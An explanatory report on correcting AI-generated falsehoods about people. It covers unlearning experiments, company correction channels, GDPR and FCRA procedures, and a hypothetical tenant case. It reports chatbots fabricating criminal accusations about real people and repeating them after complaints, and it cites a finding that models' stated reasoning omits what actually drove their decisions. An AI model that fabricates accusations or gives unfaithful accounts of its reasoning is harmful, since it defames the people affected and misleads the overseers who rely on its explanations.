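Unlearning aims to remove information instead of replacing it. The developer trains the model to fail or decline to answer questions about the target, while keeping its old answers to other questions. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to make the small model Phi-3 Mini forget ten famous people at once. They asked each question in nine wordings, with and without unrelated questions before it, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea".

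| Treatment | Questions about the ten people still answered | Other questions still answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 60.8% |
| Training the model to refuse | 74.8% | 59.2% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 67.9% | 38.8% |
| Training against the right answers (GradDiff) | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| JensUn | 6.1% | 42.4% |

Training the model to refuse, the treatment closest to an ordinary safety refusal, barely helped once the researchers reworded the questions. JensUn worked much better, but the model lost almost a third of the knowledge it should have kept. When the researchers doubled the number of people to 20, the share of questions the model still answered rose from 6.1% to 16.9%.

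JensUn's advantage comes partly from starting with a smaller training signal, which does less damage to the model's other abilities. If the model initially gives the desired refusal word a probability of q, the size of the signal is 2(1 − q) under a standard measure and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) under JensUn's. For q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and 0.046, so JensUn's initial signal is about 43 times smaller.

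Unlearned facts can also return when a developer trains the model further. In a separate test on obscure historical events, GradDiff cut correct answers to 2%, but further training on unrelated material brought them back to 51%. With JensUn, such training raised them only from 0% to 3%. Training on material about the same events raised them to 23%, but running JensUn for twice as long kept them below that level. A company that promises a subject a permanent correction should therefore test the correction again after every update.

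The details in a question can matter as much as its wording. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, unlearned facts about Harry Potter and US senators, then rewrote questions to name more people and things connected to the answer. With a method that overwrites facts with generic text, correct answers rose from 11% to 69%. With one that penalises correct answers, they fell from 13% to 4%. The first result is worrying for the people described, because a landlord who mentions an applicant's town and last employer might get information that the name alone would not bring up. The second result needs replicating, because under that method questions that already named many connected things had a higher success rate than the rest (37% against 13%), contrary to the paper's overall correlation.

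Reversing the question can also recover a fact. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that a model might fail to state an attribute of a person but still name the person when given that attribute. If a model declines to say whether Pratt lost her licence but still names her when someone asks which local teachers lost theirs, the correction has done little for her.

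All these tests used small models and mostly well-known or fictional people. Facts about a private person may be easier to remove because fewer other facts depend on them, but the researchers didn't test that. For now, the evidence favours using filters and retrieved records to correct what the model is given when it is asked a question, over trying to change what it has learned.

### What the companies offer

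OpenAI lets people file a "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses" request if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. It weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. According to a version of its privacy policy that ConductAtlas (2026) captured in March, people can ask OpenAI to correct false statements about themselves as well as remove them.

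No independent audit of these channels is known. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests for 2024, 98% of which the company completed in whole or in part. Most presumably came from users deleting their own accounts or chats, so the figure shows that OpenAI can process requests in bulk, not that it can stop a model from generating accusations against someone. Even if only one request in a hundred concerned a false statement, there would be about 7,500 such requests, far more than the 1,000 edits that caused the methods in Yang and colleagues' test to fail.

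Google's menu for ordinary search results covers links, and there is no known equivalent for false AI Overviews about people. The Munich publishers had to use a general online form, and Robby Starbuck and James Keene both allege that Google's AI continued to make false statements after they complained. Google sometimes switches off AI Overviews for particular searches, as it did for several health questions after criticism in the Guardian. But Dataconomy reports that reworded versions of those questions still produced summaries for a time, and that users could ask the same questions in Google's separate AI Mode. A person who gets one search fixed may want to try several others, with and without the name of their town or employer.

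Microsoft's record is not reassuring either, since Copilot's accusations against Martin Bernklau came back within days. A person who finds a false answer should record the date, product, exact question and full reply before complaining, because the company may not be able to reproduce the answer.

### Accuracy and correction in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see data about them, have it corrected and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to keep personal data accurate, and must normally answer a request within a month, or three in complex cases. They must also pass corrections on to those who received the data, unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (2026) turns the right to correction into practical requirements,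 such as logging each request and updating every relevant system. Those steps work for a database, but a chatbot company would have to search its logs even to find out who had received a false answer.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that it doesn't, and that people can therefore demand corrections to a chatbot's answers but not to the model itself. The EU's data-protection board said later that year that regulators must decide case by case.

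The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, is the clearest test of these duties. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a reply describing him as a man serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the reply was correct that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between the two boys he had supposedly killed was close to the real one. The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which represents him, reports that he complained to OpenAI and received a "template-answer".

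In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and retrain the model to be accurate about Holmen, and suggested a fine. noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office was mainly a sales operation, but Ireland's regulator had taken the lead by the end of June. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. The wait may continue, because the Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, according to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent* (2026).

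OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate, and noyb goes too far in treating this as an admission that the model can't comply with the law, because the duty is to take reasonable steps, not to be right every time. But a warning is hardly a reasonable step on its own. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that a company can't spread false information and then add that it may not be true. The request to retrain the model is the weakest part of the complaint, because editing and unlearning have performed poorly. OpenAI has since added web search, which noyb accepts may make the same answer less likely, so the regulator could be judging a product that has already changed.

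Regulators may find it easier to penalise OpenAI for its template reply than for the hallucination. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reviews enforcement cases, including fines against Google and Spotify for not properly explaining their refusals to erase data, even though the refusals were correct. Spain's regulator also fined Google for making people fill in a questionnaire before they could submit a request.

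### The right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people further rights when a fully automated decision seriously affects them, including the right to have a person review it. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the ruling left open how much a company must explain.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a company must tell someone it has assessed automatically. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company that made the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which of their data it used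 and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

With a language model, such a comparison is probably the most useful explanation available. The company could score an applicant's file several times with a disputed record and several times without it, because answers vary, and show the difference. Asking the model for its reasons would be less reliable, since Karvonen and Marks found that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what changed its decision. The right also has a large gap, because a decision isn't fully automated if a manager reads an AI-written reference along with other material and then decides for themselves.

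### Notice and dispute in the United States

Americans have no general right to correct personal data, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives them a fairly detailed procedure for consumer reports. An employer must send applicants a copy of the report before refusing them. A landlord only has to send a notice after refusing them, naming the company that supplied the report and explaining their rights to get a free copy and dispute errors.

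| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the report before a refusal (jobs only) | Employer | No fixed wait; five business days is customary |
| Request for a free copy after a refusal | Applicant | 60 days from the notice |
| Passing the dispute to whoever supplied the record | Reporting company | 5 business days |
| Investigation | Reporting company | 30 days, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more information |
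| Written result | Reporting company | 5 business days after finishing |

The company must delete or correct anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that a record belongs to someone else. If the company keeps the record, the applicant can add a short statement to the file. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) also mentions this right when comparing US credit reporting with European law. The applicant can ask for corrections to go to anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for a job, but the Act doesn't require an employer or landlord to reconsider.

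None of this applies unless the text is a consumer report, which is still in dispute for some AI scores.

### A tenant and someone else's eviction

Suppose Elena Ruiz applies for a flat in Chicago, and a screening company's AI summary attributes another Elena Ruiz's eviction to her. The landlord refuses her and sends the required notice. She asks for her file that day, receives it two weeks later and disputes the eviction at once. The company has until day 44 to investigate and about another week to send the result. If she sends further evidence during the investigation, the result could come as late as day 66.

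Her copy should include the court record and its source, so she can point out the wrong address. It might not include the paragraph the landlord read, if the company's software wrote it on demand and didn't save it. Correcting the record without checking the paragraph would be risky, because the same software could combine the two women's information again for her next application.

In Madrid, Ruiz would get no exact equivalent of the US notice, so she might have to ask the landlord whether a screening report played a part. She could then ask the screening company for her data and its source, which it would normally have to provide within a month. A request for correction could take another month. Unlike in the US, she could require the company to stop using the eviction record, with a few exceptions, while it checked the record's accuracy. If the landlord had relied heavily on an automated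 score, she could also demand an explanation and a review by a person.

She would be in a much weaker position if the landlord had typed her name into Google and read the AI summary. In Chicago, he wouldn't have to tell her about the search. If she somehow found out, she could complain to Google or sue for defamation, but she would first need evidence of what he saw. In Madrid, she could ask him what data he held about her, though he might truthfully reply that he had kept nothing. She could also ask Google to remove the false statement, but by then the same search might produce a different summary.

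Even where the procedure works, the landlord in either city will probably have let the flat to someone else before Ruiz gets her correction. The correction is still worth having, because the next landlord may use the same screening company.
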